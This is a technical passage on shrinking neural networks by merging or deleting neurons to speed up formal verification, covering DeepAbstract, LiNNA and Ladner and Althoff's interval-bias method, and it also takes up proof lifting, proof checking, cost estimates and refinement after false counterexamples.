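Slopes that hold only inside the region are much smaller. ReluDiff has a procedure that could supply them, although Paulsen and colleagues use it to decide which input interval to split. The procedure runs backward through the network and multiplies intervals of possible slopes by the weights. A ReLU that is always active leaves the interval unchanged, one that is always inactive sets it to zero, and one that can switch extends it to include zero. If the box in the example were $[0, 2]$, the slope of $z_2$ would lie in $[0, 2]$ and that of $z_1$ would be 1. Their difference would then have a slope between $-1$ and $1$, and the bound would be $0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. This bound is again exact, since the neurons output 2 and 3 at $x = 2$.

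The proof uses only the sample at the center of the box, and the other samples help choose the clusters.

### What the deviations cost

The deviations depend on the query region, so the user must recompute them for each image, whereas clustering happens once per network. They are also defined on the original network, so bounding $h_i - h_r$ in a deep layer with DeepPoly's back-substitution requires linear expressions for all the neurons in earlier layers. Computing those expressions is most of the work of verifying the original network.

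The recursion itself offers a way around this. The difference $h_i - h_r$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so we can treat it as one more neuron in the next layer, with the weights $v = W_{i,*} - W_{r,*}$. The abstract network can compute this neuron as well, after merging the weights $v$ into $\tilde v$ like any others, and the recursion bounds its error:

$$e_i \le \max_x \Big|\sum_{j \text{ kept}} \tilde v_j \tilde z_j + b_i - b_r\Big| + \sum_{j \text{ kept}} |\tilde v_j|\, \Delta_j + \sum_{k \text{ removed}} |v_k|\, e_k .$$

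Every quantity on the right comes from the abstract network or from the previous step, so no verifier has to run on the original network. DeepPoly takes on the order of $n^3 L^2$ operations for a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons each, and $m^3 L^2$ for an abstract network with $m$ neurons per layer. The deviations add an expression for every removed neuron, which raises the abstract network's count to about $n\,m^2 L^2$, still roughly $(n/m)^2$ times fewer operations than for the original network.

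| Neurons kept per layer | Abstract network alone | With proved deviations |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 12.5% | 25% |
| one quarter | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| one tenth | 0.1% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the work for the original network. Much of the saving seems to remain, at least when the reduction is large. But the bound is less precise, because the last two sums in the formula widen every deviation by the errors from earlier layers.

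Interval arithmetic on the original network takes even less computation, about as much as running the network a few times, but it loses the dependence between neurons at every layer. Another way to save computation is to compute the deviations once for a large region and reuse them for every query inside it. They remain valid there, but they may be too large to prove anything about a small box.

### Replacing neurons by their intervals

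We can also build the proved deviations into the abstract network. For a neuron $s$ in the next layer, the missing amount $\sum_i w_{s,i}(z_i - z_{r(i)})$ always lies within $\pm \sum_i |w_{s,i}|\,e_i$. If we let the bias of $s$ vary by up to that much, then for every input in the region, some choice of biases makes the abstract network reproduce the original exactly. So if a sound verifier proves a property for all these biases, the property also holds for the original network.

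Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, use interval biases in a simpler way that needs no representatives and no sample set. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Ladner and Althoff's paper in 2025. They first compute an interval $\mathcal{I}_i$ for every neuron of a layer that contains all its outputs in the query region. They then choose a set $B$ of neurons with narrow intervals, delete them, and add their contribution to the biases of the next layer. If $K$ is the set of kept neurons, the new weights and biases are

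$$\hat W^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}_{*,K}, \qquad \hat b^{(\ell+1)} = b^{(\ell+1)} + W^{(\ell)}_{*,B}\, \mathcal{I}_B .$$

The last product is an interval, which interval arithmetic computes in the usual way. Unlike DeepAbstract's representatives, the kept neurons keep their outgoing weights.

In the original network, the next layer receives $W_{*,K}\, z_K + W_{*,B}\, z_B + b$. For every input in the region, $z_B$ lies in $\mathcal{I}_B$, so this sum lies in $W_{*,K}\, z_K + \hat b$. The set of values that the reduced network can produce in this layer therefore contains the original values. Applying an activation function or another layer preserves this containment, so it holds in every later layer, including the output. The reduction is therefore sound, meaning that if no output of the reduced network is unsafe, no output of the original is unsafe either. The argument uses no property of ReLU,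 so it also covers sigmoid and tanh.

In the two-neuron example, $z_2$ lies in $[0, 2]$ and has the outgoing weight $-1$. Deleting it gives the output neuron a bias in $[-2, 0]$, and the output lies in

$$[0.5, 1.5] + [-2, 0] = [-1.5, 1.5] .$$

This is three times as wide as the range from the corrected recursion. The recursion describes $z_2$ relative to $z_1$, and the two rise together over the box, so only the gap of at most 0.5 remains uncertain. Ladner and Althoff's interval describes $z_2$ alone, so it allows $z_2$ to be 0 when $z_1$ is 1.5, although $z_2$ is 2 at that input. Deleting both neurons gives the same result, because the whole calculation is then interval arithmetic. In the first version of their paper, *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff note this limit for the case where a whole layer disappears.

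Intervals work better than representatives for neurons whose output barely changes over the region. Suppose a neuron's output stays in $[2.99, 3.01]$ while its representative's output ranges over $[0.5, 1.5]$. The deviation between them is at least 1.49, but the interval is only 0.02 wide, so replacing the neuron by its interval loses almost no precision. Ladner and Althoff built their method on this case. In a sigmoid network for MNIST with six layers of 200 neurons, they found that many neurons output values close to 0 or 1 for a given image. Representatives work better for neurons that vary a lot but vary together.

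Interval biases also lose the dependence between neurons in the next layer. Suppose the example had a second output equal to $-z_2$. The first output minus the second is then $z_1$, which lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$. After deleting $z_2$, each output has its own bias in $[-2, 0]$. A verifier that treats these biases as independent can only bound the difference to $[-1.5, 3.5]$, so it can no longer prove that the first output is larger. Biases that contain deviations have the same weakness, though with narrower intervals.

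### Choosing the neurons and building the network

Ladner and Althoff group neurons into what they call merge buckets. Each bucket has a value $y$ and a tolerance $\delta$, and contains the neurons whose intervals lie inside $[y - \delta, y + \delta]$. In static buckets, $y$ is a value at which the activation function levels off (0 for ReLU, 0 or 1 for sigmoid, and −1 or 1 for tanh). In dynamic buckets, $y$ is the center of a neuron's interval. Dynamic buckets help in convolutional networks that process images, where neurons for neighboring pixels in a uniform area, such as the sky, have similar outputs that may not be near 0 or 1.

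The value $y$ does not appear in the formula for the new biases. Only the width of each neuron's interval affects the error, so a narrow neuron with no similar neighbor would be just as safe to delete. Ladner and Althoff nevertheless use a dynamic bucket only if it contains several neurons. They mention that a clustering algorithm like the one in DeepAbstract could form the buckets instead, but they prefer the interval centers because these take less time to compute.

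For ReLU, a static bucket with $\delta = 0$ contains exactly the neurons that output zero throughout the region, so deleting them causes no error. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a broader reduction that removes stable ReLU neurons, meaning those that are always active or always inactive in the region. An always active ReLU is a linear function, so the next layer can take its inputs directly. Both neurons in the example are stable on $[0.5, 1.5]$, so this reduction would leave the exact formula $y = 1 - x$.

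Computing the intervals on the full network first would waste the saving, so Ladner and Althoff reduce each layer just before they verify it. Their verifier describes the possible values of a layer by a zonotope, which is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that can vary between $-1$ and $1$. Several neurons can depend on the same number, and in this way a zonotope records that they vary together. Multiplying all these vectors by a large weight matrix takes most of the work. Before doing so, the algorithm takes these steps:

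1. It encloses the current zonotope in a box, with one interval per neuron.
2. It pushes only this box through the next layer by interval arithmetic, which gives the intervals $\mathcal{I}$.
3. It fills the buckets, deletes their neurons and adds the interval biases.
4. It pushes the zonotope through the reduced layer.

The algorithm therefore never builds a zonotope for the neurons it deletes. The box at the start of each step contains every value that the kept neurons have in the original network, so the intervals are valid for the original too. Ladner and Althoff call these intervals tight, which is true for the box, but they may be wider than necessary because the box can contain combinations of values that the zonotope excludes.

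The user sets the share of neurons to keep, and the algorithm finds the tolerance $\delta$. It repeatedly multiplies $\delta$ by ten until enough neurons fall into buckets, then finds a suitable value by binary search. If the proof fails, it tries again with a larger share, up to 100%, where it verifies the original network.

A network reduced in this way is valid only within the region used to build it. Ladner and Althoff prove that it is valid for every subset of that region, which helps verifiers that split a region into parts. They also suggest enlarging the region slightly and reusing the reduced network for a controller that runs many times in similar states, such as one that holds a quadrotor at a fixed altitude. Other verifiers can treat the interval biases as additional inputs to the network.

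### Proofs that a separate program can check

Even a correct theorem doesn't protect against bugs in the program that applies it. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a small independent program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes such proofs for the method of Ladner and Althoff, and Ladner is one of its five authors. A query consists of a network $f$, a set $P$ of inputs and a set $Q$ of forbidden outputs. It is "unsat" if no input in $P$ leads to an output in $Q$, so that the property holds. For an abstract network $\hat f$, the paper combines two proofs by the rule

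$$\frac{\mathrm{unsat}(\hat f, P, Q) \Rightarrow \mathrm{unsat}(f, P, Q) \qquad \mathrm{unsat}(\hat f, P, Q)}{\mathrm{unsat}(f, P, Q)} .$$

The proof on the right concerns only the small network and would come from Marabou, a verifier that can already produce proofs. Marabou splits ReLU neurons into their two cases and records the splits in its proofs, so the proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The paper's authors expect smaller networks to give much shorter proofs. Marabou has no interval biases, but it can express one as two inequalities that bound the neuron's input from below and above, or replace it with an additional input variable that has the same range.

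The proof on the left shows that the abstraction is sound. It goes from $f$ to $\hat f$ through a chain of networks, merging neurons in one layer at each step and repeating Ladner and Althoff's argument for that layer. The checker needs only the original query and the final abstract network to rebuild the networks in between. It then compares the weights and bias intervals with the formulas. It doesn't have to search for neurons to merge, and it can use exact arithmetic, which is slow but avoids rounding errors.

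The paper's example contains an error that such a checker would catch. Three hidden neurons have the intervals $[0,0]$, $[0,0]$ and $[0.09, 0.11]$ and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so the output neuron gets a bias in $[-0.55, -0.45]$. But the paper's sample query for Marabou uses the range $[-0.05, 0.45]$. The property to prove is that the output is never negative. The two remaining neurons lie in $[0.18, 0.22]$ and $[1.4, 2]$ and have the weights −5 and 1. With the correct bias, interval arithmetic puts the output in $[-0.25, 0.65]$, which doesn't settle the question. With the wrong bias, it gives $[0.25, 1.55]$, which appears to prove the property.

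The paper proposes generating the proofs in a loop that first verifies the abstract network without recording a proof. The program produces the two proofs only when the answer is "unsat", so the earlier attempts can use any fast verifier. The scheme accepts any abstraction that has its own proof rule, so DeepAbstract's clusters could fit into it if someone wrote a rule for checking the deviations $e_i$. The paper is described as work in progress, and the next steps include implementing the scheme and measuring proof size and checking time.

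## How much verification time does the smaller network save?

The weight matrix between two fully connected layers has one entry for each pair of neurons, so its size is the product of the two widths. Halving both widths leaves a quarter of the entries, and interval arithmetic then takes a quarter of the computation. The saving for the whole network is smaller because the input and output layers do not shrink. An MNIST network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons has 688,200 weights, and 235,200 of them connect the 784 pixels to the first hidden layer. Halving every hidden layer only halves that first matrix, so 34% of the network's weights remain.

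DeepPoly does more work per weight, because back-substitution multiplies the expressions for each layer by all the earlier weight matrices in turn. If layer $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ neurons, the number of multiplications is about

$$\sum_{\ell=3}^{L} n_\ell \sum_{k=2}^{\ell-1} n_k\, n_{k-1} .$$

For the 6×300 network this comes to about 630 million. Halving the width of every hidden layer leaves 20% of that, rather than the 12.5% that cubic scaling with width would give, because the number of input pixels stays the same. These figures are best cases because they exclude the time needed to build the abstract network, lift its proofs, and try again when a proof fails.

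### How many neurons can go without hurting accuracy

Ashok and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on MNIST and reduced each one as far as their search allowed while losing at most one percentage point of test accuracy. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to their reduction rates, assuming the removed neurons were spread evenly over the hidden layers.

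| Network | Reduction rate | Accuracy lost (points) | DeepPoly operations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 15.5% | 0.40 | 71% |
| 4×100 | 15.5% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 5×100 | 21.2% | 0.21 | 60% |
| 6×100 | 13.3% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 6×50 | 5.7% | 0.10 | 89% |
| 6×200 | 30.2% | 0.10 | 44% |
| 6×300 | 39.9% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 6×1000 | 61.7% | 0.01 | 8% |

The share of neurons that merging could remove depended heavily on the network's width but little on its depth. Merging could remove only 17 of the 300 hidden neurons in the 6×50 network, but about 3,700 of the 6,000 in the 6×1000 network. Ashok and colleagues conjecture that each layer needs some minimum number of neurons and that any beyond that are redundant.

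The table supports this only in part, because the number of neurons left still grows from about 280 to about 2,300 as the networks get wider. The pattern is clearer in another experiment, where they shrank the layers until test accuracy was about 95%. The fourth, fifth and sixth hidden layers ended up with around 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. The earlier layers shrank less. Every network in the table lost less accuracy than the one point allowed, and the largest lost only 0.01 points, so a more aggressive search could perhaps have removed more neurons.

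### Verifying the small network as a replacement

Ashok and colleagues timed DeepPoly on each original network and on its abstract version, used as a replacement that needs no lifting. DeepPoly hit the one-hour time limit on the original 6×1000 network but finished in less than 21 minutes on the abstract one. For some other networks, the time fell from thousands of seconds to hundreds.

Since the hour was a time limit, the speed-up for the largest network is at least a factor of 2.8. Based on the operation count, it could be as high as 12, but that assumes neurons are removed evenly across layers, and DeepAbstract removes more from the later ones. Building the abstract network took another 214 seconds, which brings the total from 21 minutes to just under 25 minutes. LiNNA's faster heuristic would take only a few seconds for this step on the networks that Chau and colleagues tried.

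These results are less convincing because the queries were easy. According to Ladner and Althoff, DeepAbstract achieved its large reductions with a perturbation radius of 0.001, on pixel values from 0 to 1. In an image with 256 brightness levels, the levels are about 0.004 apart, so the box of allowed perturbations contains no other such image. Larger boxes are harder to verify because more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive and the linear bounds become looser.

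### Lifting the proofs to the original network

Ashok and colleagues tested lifting on a 6×300 network with 200 images. DeepPoly proved the original network robust for 197 of them in 48 minutes, or about 14 seconds per image. They then merged neurons in hidden layers 3 to 6 to different degrees, ran DeepPoly on each abstract network and lifted the results.

| Neurons removed from layers 3, 4, 5, 6 | Reduction rate | Images proved after lifting | Total time |
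|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 min |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

In the best case, removing 14.7% of the neurons saved a quarter of the time and lost two proofs. The clustering and merging took 13 seconds and the lifting 5 seconds, so DeepPoly used nearly all of the 36 minutes. The operation count predicts almost exactly this saving, since it also falls by a quarter, from 630 million to about 474 million, when 15, 50, 100 and 100 neurons are removed.

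The number of proofs that can be lifted then drops to zero within a few percentage points of further reduction. DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust on the smallest abstract network, at a reduction rate of 19.4%, but the lifted bounds were too wide to transfer any of those proofs to the original network. A 6×300 network can be reduced by 39.9% without losing much accuracy, about twice the rate at which no proofs could be lifted, so an abstract network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its proofs will transfer.

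The number of proofs that still succeed also depends on more than the reduction rate. Removing 25 more neurons from layer 4 made no proofs fail at the mild settings, while removing ten more from layer 3 made five fail. This fits the error recursion, which amplifies errors from early layers most.

A user can recover the lost proofs by running DeepPoly on the original network for the images that fail. Let $t$ be the time for the abstract network as a share of the time for the original, and let $f$ be the share of images that need this second run. If DeepPoly takes about equally long for every image, the abstraction saves time only when

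$$t + f < 1 .$$

Here $t$ is about 0.75, so the procedure saves time only if fewer than a quarter of the images fail. In the best case, five of the 200 images fail and the procedure takes about 37 minutes instead of 48. When only 63 proofs can be lifted, it takes about 68 minutes, longer than verifying the original network from the start.

These lifted proofs all use deviations sampled from data and an unsound formula, so the 195 are not yet proofs about the original network. A repaired method might verify more images or fewer, because DeepAbstract's Euclidean distance can be smaller or much larger than the region-wide deviation.

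The repair would also take time, because the corrected recursion needs back-substitution for the removed neurons too. For the network with 265 neurons removed, this raises the count from 474 million to about 601 million and shrinks the saving from a quarter to about 5%. Sound lifting could therefore save a useful amount of time only at much higher reduction rates, where DeepAbstract's lifted bounds failed completely.

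### Reducing the network separately for each query

Ladner and Althoff's interval method reduces the network separately for each image, and its proofs about the reduced network apply directly to the original. In their preprint, they tested the method on a laptop processor with CORA, their zonotope verifier. They used 100 correctly classified test images for each image network.

On fully connected MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons and a perturbation radius of 0.01, the reduced networks kept 5% to 15% of the neurons on average, and CORA could still verify all the images. This radius is ten times the one Ladner and Althoff give for DeepAbstract.

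Ladner and Althoff measured the lost precision on two 6×200 networks for MNIST, one with ReLU and one with sigmoid activations. A larger bucket tolerance $\delta$ removes neurons with wider intervals. The columns for proofs kept give the number of images verified on the reduced network as a share of those verified on the original network. The table gives the share of neurons removed, whereas Ladner and Althoff report the share that remains.

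| Radius | Tolerance $\delta$ | ReLU: removed | ReLU: proofs kept | Sigmoid: removed | Sigmoid: proofs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 45% | 76% | 76% | 69% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 45% | 100% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 44% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 69% | 92% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 72% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 71% | 100% | 41% | 100% |

For the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes more neurons but reduces precision. For the ReLU network, the tolerance barely affects the number of neurons removed, because most of the removed neurons have a negative input throughout the box and so always output zero. At a radius of 0.001, the largest tolerance even removes slightly fewer neurons. Ladner and Althoff explain that aggressive merging in early layers widens the intervals in later layers, so fewer neurons can be merged there.

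Finding such neurons requires no clustering and no sample set. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* uses a broader method that removes all stable ReLU neurons, and it also needs only bound propagation to find them. The paper reports that existing verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and PRIMA, run faster on the reduced networks, and that the simpler structure lets some tools handle networks they could not process before.

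Removing inactive neurons sets a baseline that activation clustering has to beat. At a radius of 0.001 and the smallest tolerance, Ladner and Althoff removed 71% of the neurons in their 6×200 ReLU network, nearly all of them inactive, and lost no proofs. With DeepAbstract, Ashok and colleagues removed 30.2% of the neurons in a 6×200 network while preserving accuracy, but for a 6×300 network they could lift most proofs only up to a reduction of about 15%. The comparison favors Ladner and Althoff's method in one respect, because it can choose different neurons for each image, while DeepAbstract uses one abstract network for all of them. But that single network saves little work when most of the neurons it merges would be inactive for the image anyway.

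Verification time fell roughly in proportion to the number of remaining neurons. CORA took an average of 0.97 seconds per image on the original sigmoid network and 3.76 seconds on a convolutional network. These times are short enough that fixed overheads may hide the larger savings the cost model predicts.

The automatic procedure retries with a larger network after each failed proof, so the total time for a hard image includes the failed attempts. Ladner and Althoff give an example of an MNIST image with a perturbation radius of 0.01 that needed 30% of the sigmoid network's neurons. If the procedure tried 10%, 20% and then 30%, and time were proportional to network size, the three attempts would take 60% of the time needed to verify the original network.

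Their method can also shrink the input layer, which the cost model treats as fixed. It adds a small network before the original one to copy the image, and merges pixels of similar brightness in the added network. For a convolutional sigmoid network on MNIST, an average of 28 of the 784 inputs remained, and the average verification time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. For CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and three linear layers, from the competition's 2021 benchmarks, about 10% of the neurons remained at a radius of 0.01.

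A high reduction rate is useless if the bounds become too loose. Ladner and Althoff cite another interval method, INNAbstract, which can reduce an aircraft collision-avoidance network from 300 neurons to ten. The resulting output ranges have a radius of up to $10^{17}$, which is too wide to prove any useful property.

### What the leading verifiers do

Since *DeepAbstract* appeared in 2020, other ways of speeding up verification have become dominant. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The bound propagation is similar to DeepPoly's, but α,β-CROWN also tightens its bounds by gradient ascent. If the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound picks a ReLU that can be active or inactive and splits the query into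 those two cases. It then bounds each case again and keeps splitting any it cannot settle.

None of the 13 tool descriptions in the competition report mentions merging neurons, including the one for CORA, which came sixth and whose team includes Ladner and Althoff. The descriptions are short, so a tool might use a reduction step without mentioning it. The report doesn't test activation clustering with any of these verifiers, and Ashok and colleagues tested their method only with DeepPoly.

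The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, about 24 times as many as the original 6×1000 network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties within the time limits, although some allow changes to only a single pixel. Size alone is no longer the obstacle for these tools that it was for DeepPoly in 2020.

Some much smaller networks remain difficult to verify. One benchmark contains 180 queries about networks with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons each, nearly the same size as the 6×300 network used for lifting. With an average time limit of 30 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 queries, proved the property for 25 and left 28 unresolved.

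SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs without a graphics processor and never splits a query, proved 21 queries from the same benchmark. It uses only bound propagation, and one pass through a network of this size finishes well within the time limit. Merging neurons would shorten that pass, but the deviations it introduces would loosen the bounds, and the remaining queries need tighter bounds or more splits.

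Merging could help more when a verifier has to split a query thousands of times, because it must compute bounds again after each split. The best verifiers still time out on such queries. In a test for another proposed benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries for convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

Ladner and Althoff tested this use on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Ashok and colleagues left these networks out because the training data is hard to obtain and the layers probably contain little redundancy. Ladner and Althoff reduced one network by 39%, once for the whole query region, and reused the smaller network on every part of the region that CORA split off. The average time for one property fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds,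 including the reduction. Because the result covers a single property and CORA split the inputs, it does not show how many extra splits a reduced network would need when a verifier splits neurons instead.

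## What happens when the smaller network gives a false counterexample?

When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the user still doesn't know whether the property holds for the original network. The remedy of Clarke and colleagues for programs, to split a group of states and check again, also works for networks:

1. Merge neurons to build an abstract network.
2. Run a verifier on it. If the verifier proves the property and the proof carries over to the original network, report that the property holds.
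3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, run the original network on it. If the original also violates the property, report the violation.
4. Otherwise, restore some neurons or split some clusters, and go back to step 2.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* presents this as a general scheme that works with many ways of merging and refining.

The loop ends because step 4 restores at least one neuron each time and no step merges neurons again. At worst, the abstract network becomes identical to the original, which cannot produce a spurious counterexample. This assumes that the verifier always finishes with a proof or a violation, whereas an incomplete verifier can still answer "unknown" on the full network.

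The loop can also take longer than verifying the original network directly, because it repeats the verification on a larger network after every failure. Suppose that verification time grows with the cube of the layer width, and that the loop starts with 10% of the neurons in each layer and adds another 10% after each failure. If it succeeds at 50%, its five runs take a total of 22.5% of the time needed to verify the original network. If it succeeds only at 80%, the eight runs take about 130% of that time, and if it has to restore every neuron, the ten runs take about three times as long.

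Verification time therefore depends on how many neurons are restored after each false counterexample. In a network of width 300, restoring one neuron per layer at a time could take about 75 times as long as a direct proof. Doubling the width after each failure, from an eighth of the original to the full width, adds at most 14% to the time of a direct proof.

### Failures without a counterexample

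Ashok and colleagues proposed refinement for DeepAbstract only as a next step. They could not have used the loop exactly as written above in their experiments, because DeepPoly returns bounds, not a counterexample. In many of the failed cases there was also no counterexample to find, because DeepPoly had proved the image robust on the abstract network and only the lifting failed.

For such cases, Ashok and colleagues suggest refining the neurons where the lifted bounds become too loose. The user can then tell from the failed proof which neurons to restore, without needing a counterexample.

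A verifier's approximations can also cause a false counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) distinguishes refinement that changes the network, such as splitting clusters, from refinement that tightens the numerical bounds on an unchanged network, and treats branch and bound as the second kind. Its method uses false counterexamples to find where the linear bounds are loose, which guides the next branch-and-bound split. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this gave smaller search trees and shorter running times than established methods.

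When a verifier that uses approximate bounds reports a false counterexample on the smaller network, the user can find the cause by running the input through both networks. If both label it correctly, the verifier's bounds were too loose, and the natural response is to split a ReLU. If only the original network labels it correctly, merging caused the error, and splitting ReLUs will not remove it.

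### How LiNNA restores a neuron

Chau and colleagues implemented refinement in LiNNA. They find counterexamples by running images through both networks and checking whether the labels differ, rather than by using a verifier.

Restoring a removed neuron $i$ reverses the replacement step. LiNNA takes back the shares of $i$'s outgoing weights that it had given to the basis neurons $j$, and gives $i$ its original outgoing weights again:

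$$\tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,j} \leftarrow \tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,j} - \alpha_{i,j}\, W^{(\ell)}_{*,i}, \qquad \tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,i} \leftarrow W^{(\ell)}_{*,i} .$$

In the earlier example with $R = P + 2Q$, deleting R changed the weights of P and Q from 0.5 and −1 to 0.8 and −0.4. Restoring R subtracts 0.3 and 0.6, which returns the weights to 0.5 and −1. The formula in the paper instead subtracts $\alpha_j W_{*,j}$, a multiple of the basis neuron's own weights, which would leave weights of 0.3 and 1.6. This is probably a misprint.

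The incoming weights are harder to restore, because some of the neurons they come from may also have been removed. Let T be the neuron in the next layer that takes input from P, Q and R with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.3. If LiNNA has removed both R and T and now restores only T, the weight of 0.3 has no neuron to act on. LiNNA therefore keeps a matrix $D^{(\ell)}$ that records the extra weight each basis neuron has taken over for each neuron of the next layer, including the removed ones. For T the entries are 0.3 for P and 0.6 for Q. Adding them to T's original weights on P and Q gives 0.8 and −0.4, the weights T would have had if LiNNA had never removed it.

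The error from replacing R still affects T, so T does not compute exactly what it did in the original network. LiNNA also leaves the coefficients of the other removed neurons unchanged. Refitting those coefficients with the restored neuron included could represent the removed neurons better on the samples, but it would change more weights.

### Which neuron to restore

Chau and colleagues compare three rules for choosing the neuron.

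The difference-guided rule runs the counterexample $x$ through the original network and restores the neuron with the largest gap between its output and its weighted sum,

$$\Big| z_i(x) - \sum_{j \in B^{(\ell)}} \alpha_{i,j}\, z_j(x) \Big| .$$

Like the clustering in *DeepAbstract*, this rule doesn't use outgoing weights, so it can restore a neuron that barely affects the next layer.

The look-ahead rule tries restoring each removed neuron in turn, measures how far the abstract network's output on $x$ is from the original network's output, and keeps the restoration that brings the two closest. In a 3×100 network reduced by half, choosing the first neuron to restore takes 150 trials.

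The gradient-guided rule estimates the effect on the output without these trials. It simulates one training step that changes the incoming weights of the basis neurons to bring the abstract output closer to the original. Let $s_i$ be the weighted sum that replaces neuron $i$ before this step, and $\bar s_i$ the sum after it. LiNNA restores the neuron with the largest value of

$$(\bar s_i - z_i)\,(s_i - z_i) .$$

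The formula does not quite work as it should. Its first factor should show whether the neuron's value needs to rise or fall, and its second how restoring the neuron would change that value. Suppose $z_i = 1$ and $s_i = 1.5$, so that restoring the neuron would lower its value. A training step that lowers the sum to 1.4 gives a score of 0.2, but one that raises it to 1.6 gives a higher score, 0.3, even though restoring the neuron would move the value in the opposite direction. The score $(\bar s_i - s_i)(z_i - s_i)$ would be positive in the first case and negative in the second, as intended. The program may differ from the formula in the paper.

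To compare the rules, Chau and colleagues reduced MNIST networks by 50%, took 1,000 counterexamples for each network, and counted how many neurons each rule had to restore to correct the label of each image.

| Rule | Neurons restored per image | Average time | Median time, 3×100 | Median time, 6×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-guided | most | under 1 s | 0.02 s | 0.03 s |
| Gradient-guided | fewer | 1 s | 0.05 s | 0.08 s |
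| Look-ahead | 1 to 2 (median) | 4 s | 1.11 s | 2.37 s |

The medians are more reliable than the averages, because a few runs took hours. Chau and colleagues suspect a problem with the computer in one of those cases. Look-ahead restored neurons mostly in the first hidden layer. The other two rules restored them more evenly across layers, though they also favored the first layer in deeper networks.

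Correcting single images with few restorations did not produce the best network overall. In another experiment, Chau and colleagues reduced a 5×100 MNIST network to various sizes, restored 10% of its neurons, and compared the result's test accuracy with that of a network reduced directly to the same size. The difference-guided rule gave higher accuracy than both direct reduction and look-ahead. They conclude that it is better to reduce a network slightly too far and then refine it.

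Their explanation is that refinement can focus on the relevant inputs, while the original abstraction uses the training set. The variance heuristic may also contribute, because the difference-guided rule restores the neurons that the heuristic's basis represents worst. The paper doesn't specify which images guided the refinement. If they came from the test set, part of the gain would come from fitting the images used to measure accuracy.

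### Correcting one input leaves the rest of the region open

For verification, a corrected label matters much less than it does for accuracy. Take the earlier two-neuron network and add a third neuron:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \quad z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-2), \quad y = 2z_1 - z_2 - z_3 .$$

All three neurons output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. If the sample set contains only these two inputs, the method can merge $z_2$ and $z_3$ into $z_1$, whose outgoing weight becomes $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. The second output is again a constant 0.25, so the merged network assigns the first label when $y$ is greater than 0.25.

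| Input $x$ | Original $y$ | $y$ after merging | $y$ with $z_3$ restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The input $x = 0.5$ is a counterexample in LiNNA's sense because merging changes its label from the first to the second. Restoring $z_3$ corrects the label at that input, but a test there can't show that the refined network still differs from the original elsewhere. For every $x$ between 0.875 and about 0.917, such as 0.9, the original network chooses the first label and the refined network chooses the second.

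### What a sound loop has to recompute

A sound loop also needs a new error bound after each restoration. The corrected recursion builds this bound from the region-wide deviations $e_i$ of the removed neurons, multiplied by the size of their original weights, and the error limits $\Delta_j$ of the kept neurons, multiplied by the size of the merged weights. Restoring neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ affects these quantities differently:

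- The deviation $e_i$ becomes zero. The other deviations remain valid because they compare neurons in the original network, which has not changed. If the refinement gives a removed neuron a new representative or new coefficients, however, its deviation needs a new proof.
- The restored neuron needs an error limit $\Delta_i$ of its own, because it reads inputs from earlier layers that may already contain errors.
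- The limits $\Delta$ for all later layers need recomputing, since both the merged weights and the deviations have changed. Those for earlier layers stay the same.
- The verifier's bounds on the abstract network need recomputing for the restored neuron and for all later layers, and the new margin has to exceed twice the new output error.

Restoring a neuron in the first hidden layer often helps most, but it requires repeating most of the calculation. Restoring one in the last hidden layer takes little extra work.

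Restoring a neuron can even make the error bound worse. Suppose a representative and a removed neuron have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, so the merged weight is 0. If the deviation is 0.05 and merging in earlier layers allows the representative an error of 0.3, the next neuron's error is at most

$$0 \cdot 0.3 + 1 \cdot 0.05 = 0.05 .$$

The restoration removes the deviation, but each neuron now carries an inherited error of up to, say, 0.3. These errors could have opposite signs, so the bound rises to $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. Restoring every neuron makes all errors zero, so the loop still ends with the exact network, but the bound may not improve at every step.

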